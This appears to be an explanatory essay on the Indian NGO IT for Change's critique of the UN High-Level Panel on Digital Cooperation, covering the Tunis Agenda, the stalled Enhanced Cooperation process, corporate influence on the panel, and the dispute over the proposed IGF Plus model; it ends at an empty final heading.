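# IT for Change's Critique of the UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation

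## The panel, its report and the older dispute over who makes internet policy

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the 20-member High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation in July 2018 to propose how governments, companies and others should work together on digital technology. Melinda Gates and Jack Ma chaired it. In 2020, Guterres responded to its report with a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, which included a plan for a new high-level body. IT for Change, an Indian NGO, objected to companies' role in the process, the resulting governance arrangements, and the Roadmap. Its objections are hard to understand without knowing about a dispute that had begun some fifteen years earlier, over whether governments should have a UN process of their own for making internet policy.

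IT for Change is an NGO based in Bengaluru and founded in 2000. It does research, advocacy and field projects on education, gender, governance and internet policy, and its special consultative status with the UN Economic and Social Council gives it access to UN meetings. It holds that digitalisation has become a convenient opening for the "wholesale corporatisation of social systems". Three people speak for it below. IT for Change's *ITfC Leadership Team* lists Anita Gurumurthy, a founding member, as executive director and Nandini Chami as deputy director. Parminder Jeet Singh has since left, but the IT for Change annual report for 2020–21 lists Singh and Gurumurthy as executive directors, so Singh held the post during the argument over the Roadmap.

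The World Economic Forum profile *Parminder Jeet Singh* lists Singh as a member of two UN groups, one on improving the UN's internet forum and another on new arrangements for global internet policy. Singh was also a founding member of the Just Net Coalition, according to the Bot Populi author page *Parminder Jeet Singh*. That coalition of civil society groups led an open letter to Guterres in March 2021, which IT for Change signed. Because the two organisations share people, it is easy to attribute the coalition's statements to IT for Change, but they need to be distinguished.

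### Two models, and a summit that used both words

In multilateral governance, governments decide together, with or without consulting others. In multistakeholder governance, companies, civil society and technical experts take part alongside governments, in some versions as equals. The important difference is who makes the final decision. Suppose states want a common rule on how online platforms may move personal data across borders. In a multilateral process, a platform company can submit comments and lobby the delegations, but the states adopt the text. In the strongest kind of multistakeholder process, the company's nominee helps decide the text and has the same standing as every other participant, including governments. Many multistakeholder processes are weaker than this. Some are forums that only discuss policy, and hardly anyone in this dispute objects to those.

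The baseline for the whole argument is the *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), from the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Governments at the summit did not choose between the multilateral and multistakeholder models. They wanted international management of the internet to be "multilateral, transparent and democratic", with companies, civil society and international organisations taking a full part alongside governments. A few paragraphs later, they called for a multistakeholder approach "as far as possible, at all levels".

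A division of labour keeps these statements from conflicting. The governments called policy authority over public policy issues on the internet "the sovereign right of States". They gave the private sector an important role in the technical and economic fields, and civil society an important role "especially at community level". The phrase "in their respective roles" recurs through the text, including in its definition of internet governance. Those who want governments to decide can cite that phrase, while advocates of shared decisions can reply that the same definition has governments, companies and civil society all developing and applying the "shared principles, norms, rules" that shape the internet.

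Two processes came out of Tunis. The first was the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual meeting held since 2006 and open to all these groups. Governments gave it a long list of tasks, most of which involve discussion, such as debating public policy issues, exchanging good practice and helping developing countries to take part. It may also identify emerging issues and, "where appropriate, make recommendations". But it has "no oversight function" and does not replace any existing organisation, and the governments described it as a "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process".

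The second was Enhanced Cooperation. Under paragraph 69 of the Tunis Agenda, its purpose is to let governments act "on an equal footing" when they make international public policy for the internet. It excludes day-to-day technical matters that have no bearing on public policy. The equal footing is among governments, not between governments and companies. In *Developing Countries in the Emerging Global Digital Order*, Singh reads the summit's insistence on an equal role for all countries as a clear reference to the United States, whose government then had sole control over ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's names and addresses.

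The governments asked the Secretary-General to start the process by the end of March 2006, with all stakeholders involved "in their respective roles". They also asked the relevant organisations to begin processes of their own and report on them every year, but they did not name a new body. Delegates who wanted one could cite another paragraph, in which governments declared the need for a "transparent, democratic, and multilateral process" that might lead to a "suitable framework or mechanisms". Their opponents could cite the next two words, "where justified", and add that existing organisations already had their instructions. The text supports both readings, because the governments had agreed on a name and a purpose but put off deciding what form the process would take.

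### Why Enhanced Cooperation stalled

In 2013 and 2014, a working group under the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), which follows up the summit's decisions, tried and failed to agree on how to carry out Enhanced Cooperation. At the ten-year review of WSIS in 2015, the General Assembly noted the "divergent views" of member states and asked for a second group. The CSTD's *Report of the Chair of the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2018) records that group's work. The group comprised 22 member states and 20 members from business, civil society, the technical and academic communities and international organisations, and its chair was a Brazilian ambassador, Benedicto Fonseca Filho. It met five times between September 2016 and January 2018 and received 37 written contributions in response to its two opening questions.

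The members could not agree on institutions. Some wanted a new mechanism, possibly an intergovernmental one, and others saw no need for it. They also debated whether to give the General Assembly or the Commission a larger role, and how Enhanced Cooperation should relate to the IGF. At the last meeting they considered two versions of the chair's draft report, then decided to submit no recommendations. The chair wrote that they differed even on the nature, objectives and scope of the process, which meant they could not agree on what they were supposed to implement.

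*Analysis Of The Working Group On Enhanced Cooperation On Public Policy Issues* (Hill, 2018) offers a sharper explanation of the deadlock. Richard Hill is a former official of the International Telecommunication Union and an active member of the Just Net Coalition, so this is one camp's view. On Hill's account, one side thought that existing mechanisms worked well and needed only more transparency, more inclusiveness and more internet governance forums. The other side thought that they did not work and that something very different was necessary, though its members disagreed about what. Both sides preferred no report to the one they were likely to get, because supporters of the status quo did not want a text that proposed new mechanisms, and supporters of change thought that a text without such proposals would imply that none were needed. If Hill is right, a third working group with the same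 members would presumably have ended in deadlock too.

Hill also accused the defenders of existing arrangements of inconsistency. They opposed a new UN body for internet policy while taking questions such as spam and the free flow of data to the World Trade Organization, where negotiations are neither open nor inclusive. The charge is partisan, but it matters because governments negotiate international rules for the digital economy even without an agreed place to do so in the UN.

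Singh agreed, and he criticised developing countries even though he campaigns on their behalf. During the 2015 review, the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' negotiating bloc at the UN, had asked for an intergovernmental forum on Enhanced Cooperation and promised detailed proposals "at a later stage". But when the second working group met, according to Singh, very few developing countries answered its questionnaire. Almost all of those that did asked for a new institution, again without giving details. Singh also blames developed countries for insisting on holding the 2015 review in New York, away from the Geneva delegations that knew the subject, which he calls "a deliberate attempt to weaken the WSIS follow up". Still, his account suggests that the demand's own supporters did not work it out.

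Enhanced Cooperation mattered so much to IT for Change because the group saw it as the one opening, already agreed on paper, through which poorer countries could have had an equal say in digital policy norms. Singh argues that platform companies, nearly all of them in the United States, collect data from developing countries without paying for it, turn it into what the paper calls "digital intelligence", and use that to dominate one sector after another, from transport to farming. With no UN body for digital policy, richer countries continue to write the norms by default.

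According to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*, the UN General Assembly adopted the *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* by consensus on 17 December 2025, closing the twenty-year review of WSIS. In it, member states reaffirmed that internet governance should follow the Geneva and Tunis outcomes, "including in relation to enhanced cooperation". They recalled the second working group but set up no successor to it. They did make the IGF a permanent forum of the United Nations, and asked it to work on a dialogue among governments, with all stakeholders taking part. This gives the Group of 77 a little of what it had wanted, within the multistakeholder forum.

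### The panel and its report

Guterres appointed the panel less than six months after the second working group broke up. He did so on his own initiative, without negotiation among member states. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, he called the existing means and levels of international cooperation "unequal to the challenge" of digital change. The 20 members, including the two chairs, came from government, business, civil society, universities and the technical community. They served in a personal capacity, so they did not commit their governments or companies. A small donor-funded secretariat in New York and Geneva supported them.

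Under its terms of reference, included in the Internet Governance Forum's *Annexes* (2019), the panel was to identify good practices, gaps and challenges in digital cooperation and recommend "effective, inclusive, accountable systems" for it. The subjects ranged from inclusive finance and employment to trade and cross-border data flows. The panel could only advise, and the result was to be an independent contribution to public debate that would support member states in their own consultations. It had to avoid duplicating existing forums and respect current UN structures "as well as national, technical community and industry prerogatives" in developing and governing digital technologies. The terms do not mention Enhanced Cooperation.

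The panel had nine months to do its work. At the outset, IISD, which reports on UN processes, said the panel planned to meet in New York in September 2018 and in Geneva in January 2019, with regional consultations in Asia and Africa. The panel gathered concerns and ideas in the autumn, and an open call brought in 167 written submissions by January. In the spring of 2019 it tested draft recommendations with the people it had consulted. It submitted its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, on 10 June 2019, eleven months after it was appointed and about nine months after its first meeting was due.

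By "digital cooperation" the panel meant ways of working together on the social, ethical, legal and economic effects of digital technology, a much wider subject than the internet policy discussed at Tunis. *Report of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, which the Internet Governance Forum published for comment, counts more than a thousand existing mechanisms for such cooperation and argues that many cannot keep up with the pace of change. The panel says that governments must strengthen multilateralism and that multistakeholder cooperation must "complement" it. It accepts that only governments can make laws, but says that companies, academics, technologists and civil society must help assess the effects of technology and develop shared norms and standards. It adds that "soft" measures such as principles, standards and certification should go ahead without waiting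 for binding agreements. The members endorsed the report as a whole but were not unanimous on every recommendation.

The panel made five sets of recommendations. In the first, it wanted every adult to have affordable access to digital networks, and to financial and health services through them, by 2030. The same set called for shared "digital public goods", policies to include women and marginalised groups, and common measures of progress. The second proposed regional and global help desks to build the capacity of governments and others. The third, on human rights, asked for a UN review of how existing agreements apply to new technologies, for social media companies to respond to concerns about abuses, and for autonomous systems whose decisions people can explain and answer for. The fourth called for a Global Commitment on Digital Trust and Security. The fifth asked the Secretary-General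 to consult quickly and openly on new mechanisms for global digital cooperation, starting from three possible models.

The last set reopened the question on which the working groups had failed, and most of the later dispute is about it. United Nations' *High-Level-Panel for Digital Cooperation Launches Report & Recommendations* has Guterres hoping for a "global conversation" among the private sector, civil society, governments and academia. The main dates run as follows:

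- **12 July 2018:** Guterres appoints the panel.
- **10 June 2019:** The panel submits *The Age of Digital Interdependence*.
- **11 June 2020:** Guterres launches the Roadmap, a date that the United Nations' *Update on Roadmap implementation* (2021) confirms.
- **8 March 2021:** The Just Net Coalition and 15 other initial signatories, IT for Change among them, send Guterres an open letter against the proposed High-Level Multistakeholder Body. The full text is in ALAI's *Opposition to a Big Tech dominated body for global digital governance*.
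- **22 September 2024:** The General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation and AI governance, in resolution 79/1, which the United Nations (2025) cites in a draft for the twenty-year review. Member states are due to review the compact in 2027, as Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, points out.

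## Corporate influence on the panel

Critics of the panel object to its members, its funding, and the premise that anyone with a "stake" in digital technology should help make the rules. *Rescuing Our Common Agenda from the Post-Democratic Abyss*, an article in Bot Populi, a web magazine that has also interviewed Chami, makes the argument most fully. Its references suggest that it dates from early 2022. Its authorship is unconfirmed, so it can't safely be treated as IT for Change's own statement. No statement by IT for Change about the panel from 2018 or 2019 has been found. IT for Change's documented criticism starts in 2021 and mostly concerns the Roadmap. While the panel was working, the complaint about its membership came from other NGOs.

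### The members

The panel's annexes, which the Internet Governance Forum published in July 2019, give an affiliation for each of the 20 members. Sorted by affiliation, they divide like this:

| Main affiliation | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 6 | Jack Ma (Alibaba), Vinton Cerf (Google), Kira Radinsky (eBay), Fadi Chehadé (Chehadé & Company), Sophie Soowon Eom (Adriel AI and Solidware), Marina Kolesnik (executive and entrepreneur) |
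| Government, serving or former | 4 | Mohammed Al Gergawi (United Arab Emirates), Nikolai Astrup (Norway), Bogolo Kenewendo (Botswana), Doris Leuthard (Switzerland, former president) |
| Universities and research | 4 | Yuichiro Anzai, Cathy Mulligan, Edson Prestes, Jean Tirole |
| NGOs | 3 | Isabel Guerrero Pulgar (IMAGO Global Grassroots), Nanjira Sambuli (World Wide Web Foundation), Dhananjayan Sriskandarajah (Oxfam GB) |
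| Philanthropy | 1 | Melinda Gates (Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation) |
| Other or mixed | 2 | Marina Kaljurand (Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace), Akaliza Keza Ntwari (ICT advocate and entrepreneur) |

Business was the largest group, with 30 per cent of the seats, or 40 per cent if Ntwari and Gates are included. Gates is hard to classify because she sat as co-chair of a foundation, but the Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, introduced her as "Melinda Gates from Microsoft". Even at 40 per cent, business had no majority, and only three members worked for large platform companies, though one of them co-chaired the panel. None of the members' affiliations was a trade union, a consumer organisation, or a competition or data protection authority, so people whose job is to confront platform companies were largely missing.

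The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of groups that use the internet for social justice, raised concerns about corporate influence in a letter around the time of the panel's first meeting in September 2018. Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International also signed the letter. The signatories welcomed the panel, but thought it "weighted towards business" and were disappointed that so few members came from civil society. They were also uneasy that several came from huge multinationals with "vested interests" in how governments and others would coordinate digital policy. They found the membership skewed towards the global North. Seven of the 20 members came from countries in the Group of 77 and China, according to figures in the annexes.

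The UN's answer is that members spoke for themselves, and in its Roadmap it also praises an "unprecedented mix" of disciplines and sectors. Google and Alibaba therefore had no formal delegate, but a person who serves in a personal capacity keeps the same salary and shares. A better reply is that some members were not obvious friends of dominant companies. Sriskandarajah ran a large anti-poverty charity, and Tirole won a Nobel prize for work on market power and how to regulate it.

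How the Secretary-General's office chose these 20 people is unclear. The Internet Society (2019), a non-profit that promotes an open internet, said it had supported the panel's efforts from the beginning but had expressed concern about "the lack of transparency in its composition". The Internet Governance Project also disliked top-down selection, but for reasons opposite to those in Bot Populi. It feared that closer ties to the UN would give states more influence over internet governance, and it wanted the internet community to build its own process.

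### The money and the help

Thirteen donors gave the panel money or in-kind support. Eight were governments: China, Denmark, Finland, Israel, Norway, Qatar, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. Four were foundations: the Robert Bosch Stiftung, the Ford Foundation, the Global Challenges Foundation and the UN Foundation. The other was the IGF secretariat. Neither the Gates Foundation nor any company is on the list. If any donor gained a seat through its donation, it was more likely a government, since two of the three serving ministers on the panel came from donor countries, Norway and the United Arab Emirates. But the annexes give no amounts, so they don't show whether one donor covered most of the cost.

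The panel thanked roughly seventy partners for supporting its consultations. They include Alibaba, JD.com, Infosys, Nokia, Tata Consultancy Services and Verizon, along with the World Economic Forum and the International Chamber of Commerce. The list also includes APC and Access Now, which had both signed the critical letter. Being a partner evidently did not make an organisation compliant, and it is weak evidence that the organisation got what it wanted from the panel.

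Staff may matter more, because members with assistants could read more drafts and propose more wording than members without them in the nine months the panel had to cover subjects from health services to cybersecurity. The annexes name four people who supported Ma and two who supported Gates, but do not give their employers. They name nobody who supported the other 18 members.

The consultations also leaned somewhat towards business. The panel and its secretariat engaged with 203 companies, 125 civil society organisations, and 188 think tanks and academic institutions. Of about 1,200 core participants, 39 per cent came from North America and Europe and 7 per cent from South and Central Asia. The panel admitted that it "did not wholly avoid a skew towards male and Western voices".

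### What the panel recommended about companies

If companies had steered the panel, the effect should be visible in its recommendations about them. The panel's report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, has a section on regional and global economic policy cooperation, but none of its five sets of recommendations contains a proposal on mergers, market dominance or how to tax digital companies. On data, the panel asked for shared digital public goods but did not address who profits from the data that platforms collect in developing countries, the question that most concerns Singh.

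The panel went a little further on corporate accountability. It called on social media companies to respond to concerns about human rights abuses, but proposed no legal duty or penalty. In one sentence of its opening declaration, which the Internet Governance Project quotes, the panel blamed both "exploitative behaviour by companies" and "regulation that stifles innovation and trade". An annex of principles drawn from the consultations includes "means of redress", but also a wish for power to be "balanced across sectors, without centralised top-down control". That wording offers little support for the view that governments should have authority over companies.

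These gaps fit the charge of corporate influence, but they have other possible causes. The terms of reference listed inclusive finance, entrepreneurship and trade among the panel's themes, but not competition or tax. Under the terms, the panel was also to respect industry's "prerogatives". The omission may therefore have originated with whoever wrote the terms, before Ma or Cerf had attended a meeting. The recommendation that every adult should have access to digital financial services suited Ma, whose Alibaba had a payments affiliate, Ant Financial, and the Gates Foundation, which has long promoted such services. But it too may have come from the terms, which already included inclusive finance. Governments were also divided on tax and data, and a panel seeking consensus might have avoided both subjects even without company representatives.

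Several kinds of record could settle the matter:

- successive drafts, with each member's comments, would show whether a proposal on competition or tax existed and who removed it;
- the list of candidates and the reasons for choosing among them would show whether companies had lobbied for seats;
- the sums from each donor, and the employers of the co-chairs' assistants, would show who bore the costs;
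- declarations of interest would show what each member stood to gain.

The lack of a conflict-of-interest rule in the terms of reference is a fair criticism, whatever the drafts might reveal. *ReGroup*, a newsletter from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, carries a more recent call for "strict transparency and conflict-of-interest rules" whenever the UN works with technology companies, to keep cooperation from becoming "institutional capture". If such rules had been in place in 2018, the critics would have had less need to infer corporate influence from a list of names.

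### Who is entitled to a say

The article in Bot Populi mainly criticizes the idea of a stake, so its argument doesn't depend on how the panel's business members behaved. It also attacks the choice of co-chairs, whom it calls "icons of digital capitalism/philanthro-capitalism", but treats them as a symptom rather than the main problem.

Multistakeholder governance comes from the early internet, which governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society managed together. Its supporters extend that practice to public policy, so that having an interest in a subject entitles someone to a say in governing it. In a democracy, people have a say because they will live under the rules, whether or not they have a professional, technical or financial interest in them. The article argues that the stakeholder principle is displacing the democratic one, and calls the result "post-democratic".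 It cites the activist scholar Michael Gurstein, who held that decisions by stakeholders are decisions by the governed only in the trivial sense that stakeholders are also people.

"Equal footing" then makes the change look fair. In the negotiation over how platforms may move personal data across borders, a platform company, a government and a small NGO might each have one seat. The company brings lawyers, engineers and knowledge of its own systems that nobody else has. The government answers, at least in principle, to millions of people who will live with the outcome. Giving them equal standing does not reduce the company's advantages, and it removes the government's one advantage. IT for Change therefore argues that equal footing "hides the workings of power".

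Some of the article's evidence is less relevant because it concerns partnerships that promote policies or deliver services. The article cites the Alliance for Affordable Internet, whose members included Google, Microsoft, Facebook and UN Women, as a body that served market interests in the name of affordable access. It also alleges that a vaccination programme in Bangladesh doubled as an enrolment drive for digital identity. Even if both accounts are right, they do not show how an advisory panel reaches its conclusions.

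IT for Change's own staff put the case more carefully. In a statement at the IGF in December 2021, Gurumurthy stressed the "responsibility and legitimacy of states in digital governance". Chami said in a 2025 interview with Bot Populi that critics want civil society to take part and value forums such as the IGF. They reject the demand that everyone there should have an equal footing, because it becomes unclear "who is representing whom". Chami also objected that supporters never explain how dialogue is supposed to lead to rules. On this view, a method that works for managing internet names and addresses is a poor way to decide about human rights, security or data flows.

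Corporate influence is a particular concern for developing countries. A small state's vote in the General Assembly counts as much as a large one's, but the state loses that protection when decisions move to a body where companies from rich countries also have seats. *Multistakeholderism* (2023), a paper from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, and the Transnational Institute (TNI), a research and advocacy group, argues that the practice undermines multilateralism and limits those countries' role in global governance.

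Multilateral governance, the proposed alternative, is only as democratic as the governments in it. In its 2018 letter, APC said that authoritarian measures by states had made civil society wary of any move to consolidate government control over the digital sphere. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Defending Democratic Norms in Global Tech Governance* similarly warns that "joint government control" could threaten privacy and even the internet's ability to work as one network. A citizen whose government censors the internet may benefit more from an independent NGO's seat than from the government's vote. The Bot Populi article concedes that international law has long served rich countries and transnational corporations. It calls for a "people-centric multilateralism" but offers no procedure that would give people in undemocratic states a voice. Chami acknowledged that corporate power had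 entered the multilateral process on tobacco control "under other hats".

APC sees no need to choose between cooperation among states and cooperation with other groups. *APC contribution to the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2018) described the two as "mutually reinforcing". After the panel reported, APC's *Response to the report of the UN Secretary General's High Level Panel* (2019) called both forms of governance necessary, thanked the panel for its openness to input, and did not repeat APC's complaint about business members. This position is sensible as long as the non-governmental side only advises. But it leaves open whose view should prevail when a government and a company disagree about a binding rule, which is the case the critics have in mind. The panel never faced that case because it had no power to make decisions.

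### The Global Redesign Initiative

The open letter of March 2021 claims that consultation with companies was meant to turn into decision-making by them. As evidence, it cites the World Economic Forum's Global Redesign Initiative. The Bot Populi article does not mention this project, but criticises the Forum for other things, including its more recent talk of "stakeholder capitalism" and the Earth Bank of Codes, a genome data scheme that the Forum initiated.

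The Forum began the initiative in 2009, after the financial crisis. According to Carnegie Council's *WEF Proposes a Public-Private United "Nations"*, 700 experts worked in more than 40 thematic groups for a year and a half and produced 500 pages of specific recommendations. The World Economic Forum's *Everybody's Business* (2010) presents the result as an effort to make international institutions "more proactive and strategic, more inclusive". Critics see a more ambitious plan, which Carnegie Council's *Multi-stakeholder Governance Seeks to Dislodge Multilateralism* (2013) describes as a "partial replacement for intergovernmental decision-making" and Gleckman (2016), in *Multi-stakeholder Governance*, describes as "marginalising" it.

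The letter, as ALAI reproduces it, quotes a guide to the initiative from the University of Massachusetts Boston. According to the guide, "multistakeholder consultations" should evolve into "multi-stakeholder governance", in which companies and other non-state actors would share responsibility for global policy decisions. The plan was to start with problems that have "an online dimension". As more problems came to have one, multistakeholder institutions would become the default everywhere. The signatories found the resemblance to the UN's plans "rather eerie".

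The resemblance is real, but the letter relies on a critical guide for its description of the Forum's aims, and Gleckman's essay was published by TNI, one of the letter's first signatories. The Forum's links to the panel are limited. It helped with consultations, and Kolesnik belonged to its Young Global Leaders programme. The UN also did not need to get the idea from the Forum, because governments at Tunis had already called for a multistakeholder approach in 2005, five years before the initiative reported. Those governments did not endorse companies deciding public policy as their equals. Evidence that the UN was moving towards that would have to come from the powers of the bodies it later proposed.

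## The three proposed architectures and the objection to IGF Plus

The panel could not agree on one new arrangement for digital cooperation, so it outlined three and asked Guterres to consult on them. The outlines appear in the Internet Governance Forum's *Three Possible Architectures for Global Digital Cooperation*, which reproduces part of the report's fourth chapter. William Drake, an internet governance scholar, writes in CircleID's *Considerations on the High-Level Panel's "Internet Governance Forum Plus" Model* (2019) that they take up three of the report's 47 pages. Much is therefore vague, including how most participants would be selected, but the panel stated clearly that none of the new bodies would make binding rules.

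### IGF Plus

IGF Plus would keep the annual forum and add units to it. The panel wanted to fix two weaknesses of the IGF: its discussions lead to little that anyone can act on, and too few governments and companies take part, especially from small and developing countries.

An Advisory Group, based on the IGF's existing Multistakeholder Advisory Group, would prepare the annual meeting and choose each year's main policy issues. The Secretary-General could appoint its members for three years on the advice of member states and stakeholder groups. A Cooperation Accelerator would look for points of agreement among existing coalitions and bring new coalitions together. Its members would come from civil society, business, governments and large technology events such as the Web Summit. An Observatory and Help Desk would follow trends in digital policy and direct requests for help, such as one from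 a ministry drafting a law, to an organisation that could answer them.

Most of the dispute is about the remaining unit, the Policy Incubator. When someone reported a gap in regulation, the incubator would check whether existing norms could fill it. If they could not, it would bring together people and organisations with a stake in the subject to draft proposals for governments and other decision-makers. It would later ask those who adopted a proposal how it was working. The panel saw this as the missing link between forums that identify gaps and institutions that can close them.

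### The two looser models

The Distributed Co-Governance Architecture, or COGOV, copies the way engineers develop internet standards, in groups that the participants form and run themselves. Governments, companies, civil society and others concerned with an issue could set up a Digital Cooperation Network to design norms for it within a limited time. Permanent Network Support Platforms would host these networks and find resources for them, without interfering in their membership or work. A Network of Networks would loosely coordinate the networks and platforms and organise an annual forum. Design would be separate from enforcement, so each government could decide whether to turn a network's norms into law.

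The Digital Commons Architecture draws on treaties that treat the sea or outer space as shared by everyone. The panel thought some parts of the digital world, such as common internet protocols, need similar care. Work would run in separate tracks, each led by a UN agency, an industry or academic consortium, or a multistakeholder forum. A track on AI in health, for instance, might require pooling data and agreeing on privacy measures and common standards. Participants at an annual meeting would discuss the tracks' reports and how stakeholders had used earlier guidance.

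| | IGF Plus | COGOV | Digital Commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What comes out | Policy proposals for governments and other bodies to adopt | Voluntary norms, which authorities may turn into law | Guidance, and a collection of norms and practices |
| Who pays | A trust fund open to contributions from everyone, including business | No main funder named | Voluntary contributions, perhaps membership fees for companies, and a trust fund to help civil society and the least developed countries take part |
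| Link to the UN | A secretariat linked to the Secretary-General's office | No UN office specified, though all three models give the UN a light convening role | A small secretariat within the UN |

IGF Plus soon became the favourite. In the NRIs Task Force's *Consultations run across the National, Regional, Sub-Regional and Youth IGF Initiatives* (2020), 85 per cent of respondents preferred it. Close to 90 per cent found the Policy Incubator useful, and 84 per cent wanted the forum to issue recommendations, although respondents also broadly supported keeping it a forum that takes no decisions. Organisers of local IGFs had recruited the 111 respondents through their own networks, so a preference for a model built on the IGF was to be expected, and the sample was small. Those who commented on COGOV generally found it complex and hard to understand.

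The open letter of March 2021 names only IGF Plus among the three models. IT for Change has no documented objection to COGOV or the Digital Commons Architecture. Its own writing about the IGF's powers predates the panel.

### An illustration: one proposal in the Policy Incubator

In a hypothetical case, a consumer group asks the Policy Incubator to examine what happens to people's personal data when a foreign company buys the app that holds it. The incubator has to decide whether there is a gap in the rules. Only some countries' laws cover such sales. If the participating platform companies persuade everyone else that existing contracts are good enough, the request ends before any government has considered it.

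Suppose instead that the request goes ahead. The incubator forms a policy group of three platform companies, a trade association, officials from five ministries, two NGOs and a law professor. The NGOs want the buyer to ask every user for consent. The companies object that this would prevent most sales, and the group settles on thirty days' notice and a chance for users to delete their data. It sends the text to governments, many of which ignore it. But a small ministry with no draft of its own copies the text into a bill, which parliament passes, and a regional organisation recommends the text to its members. Two years later another NGO asks for a consent rule, and the incubator replies that a norm on the subject already exists.

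The incubator has decided what counts as a gap, written the text that others copied and then used that text to turn away a later request, all without making a binding decision. The companies have helped write a rule that is now law in one country. But the parliament could have changed the bill, and the NGOs got a notice period that they might not have won in a closed trade negotiation.

One supporter of IGF Plus came close to saying that the incubators would make policy. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Contribution to the Secretary-General's Roadmap on the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2020) recommends consolidating "the policy development role of the IGF (through the incubators)" so that the forum has clear value for states. The critics were therefore not alone in seeing a policy role in IGF Plus, and civil society was divided over whether to welcome it.

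Drake's doubts were more practical. The second working group on Enhanced Cooperation had spent years arguing over whether any policy gaps existed, and every request to the incubator would raise the same question. Regulators might also resent a group that offered uninvited help with a gap in their own field.

### The mandate objection

Annex 1 of the open letter contains a legal and historical argument against IGF Plus. It is mainly directed at the High-Level Multistakeholder Body that the Roadmap later proposed, but the signatories treat the two as parts of one plan. The argument runs roughly as follows:

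1. WSIS created the IGF for discussing internet policy and Enhanced Cooperation for making it.
2. The UN General Assembly has called these processes distinct, in order to keep the IGF out of policy-making.
3. A UN working group on improving the IGF considered giving it a more substantive policy role and rejected the idea.
4. IGF Plus would bring that role back, in a setting where nominees of companies and governments sit as equals.

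The signatories conclude that there is "no scope" for a model that mixes the functions of the IGF and Enhanced Cooperation. Brave New Europe's copy of the letter, *Civil Society Groups Oppose Plans for a Big Tech Dominated Body*, wrongly dates the two phases of WSIS to 2013 and 2015. ALAI's copy gives the correct years, 2003 and 2005.

WSIS's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) largely supports the signatories' separation of policy dialogue from policy-making. Governments set up the IGF for "policy dialogue", and in a different paragraph recognised the need for "development of public policy by governments in consultation with all stakeholders". But they also allowed the IGF to make recommendations where appropriate. The signatories write elsewhere in the letter that the forum has "no avenues or means for recommendation-making", which may describe its practice but not its mandate.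 According to Drake, recommendations were too controversial in the IGF's early years. The governments at Tunis also urged international organisations to give all stakeholders a chance to "participate in policy decision-making relating to Internet governance". The incubator could probably draft proposals for others to adopt under this text. Its monitoring of adopted policies is harder to fit, because the Agenda gives the IGF no oversight function, though collecting feedback is a mild form of oversight.

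The General Assembly did use the word "distinct". IT for Change's *Response to the questionnaire issued by CSTD Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2012) quotes resolutions of 2010, 2011 and 2012 under which the Secretary-General is to pursue Enhanced Cooperation and the IGF through "two distinct processes", which "may be complementary". (The submission is probably from 2013, when the working group began work.) The Centre for Internet and Society, another Indian organisation, reached a similar view in its *Inputs to the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2016), which calls the term "Enhanced Cooperation" unclear but its separation from the IGF clear.

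So the IGF cannot replace Enhanced Cooperation, but it doesn't follow that the IGF can never grow. The quoted sentence also doesn't mention preventing mission creep, which the signatories say was the Assembly's purpose. Members of the second working group evidently did not think the wording had settled the matter, because they were still discussing whether the IGF could support Enhanced Cooperation at their last meeting (transcript in UNCTAD, 2018).

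The weakest premise is that similar ideas had already been rejected. The working group on IGF improvements, under the same UN commission as the groups on Enhanced Cooperation, met five times in 2011 and 2012. It certainly received similar ideas. The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development's *Chairman's draft summary of responses/recommendations to the Questionnaire* (2011) lists suggestions that the IGF make specific recommendations and convey them to national governments. Another suggestion, similar to the Policy Incubator, was that thematic groups coordinated by members of the advisory group turn the forum's discussions into input for policy-making elsewhere. The columns for the status of each suggestion are blank.

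In the *Report of the Working Group on Improvements to the Internet Governance Forum* (United Nations, 2012), the group's members said they wanted to keep the IGF "non-binding, non-decision-making and non-duplicative". On outcomes, they asked for clearer policy questions and for messages that show where opinions converge and diverge. They did not recommend a new policy role, but they did not explicitly reject one, and they reaffirmed the Tunis mandate, including its paragraph on recommendations. An earlier report (United Nations, 2011) records a "significant divergence of views" among member states on concrete proposals, so the ideas may have been dropped because nobody could agree on them. It is fair to say that the group considered the ideas and did not adopt them, but the signatories' claim that they were "expressly considered" and "rejected" is stronger than these documents support. Singh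 sat on the group, so the claim may rest on what members said in its meetings.

The panel did not specify how participants in the incubator would reach decisions. Still, the signatories' assumption that companies would take part as equals is reasonable, because the IGF already works on an equal footing and the incubator would involve "all stakeholders concerned". Well before the panel, *Response to the Questionnaire of CSTD's Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (Singh, 2016), a submission for IT for Change, accepted equal footing in the IGF because it keeps discussion free and open, but ruled it out for making public policy. Whether that principle also rules out equal footing in the incubator depends on whether a non-binding proposal counts as policy.

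The argument shows that IGF Plus could not lawfully replace Enhanced Cooperation, but not that the UN lacked the authority to strengthen the IGF. IT for Change had wanted a stronger forum. In its submission to the first working group on Enhanced Cooperation, it proposed that the IGF discuss issues in advance, supply much of the agenda for a new policy body and, where possible, see that body's draft proposals. It also wanted public money to pay for the forum, whereas the panel invited businesses to contribute.

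The important difference is who receives the proposals. In IT for Change's design, a multistakeholder forum would send them to a UN body in which governments decide. The panel's incubator would send them to whichever governments and organisations chose to use them. The signatories feared that, with no UN body responsible for digital policy, proposals from the new multistakeholder arrangements would become global norms by default. This argument is more persuasive than the claim about the mandate, and it doesn't depend on what a working group did in 2012.

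### A body led by governments

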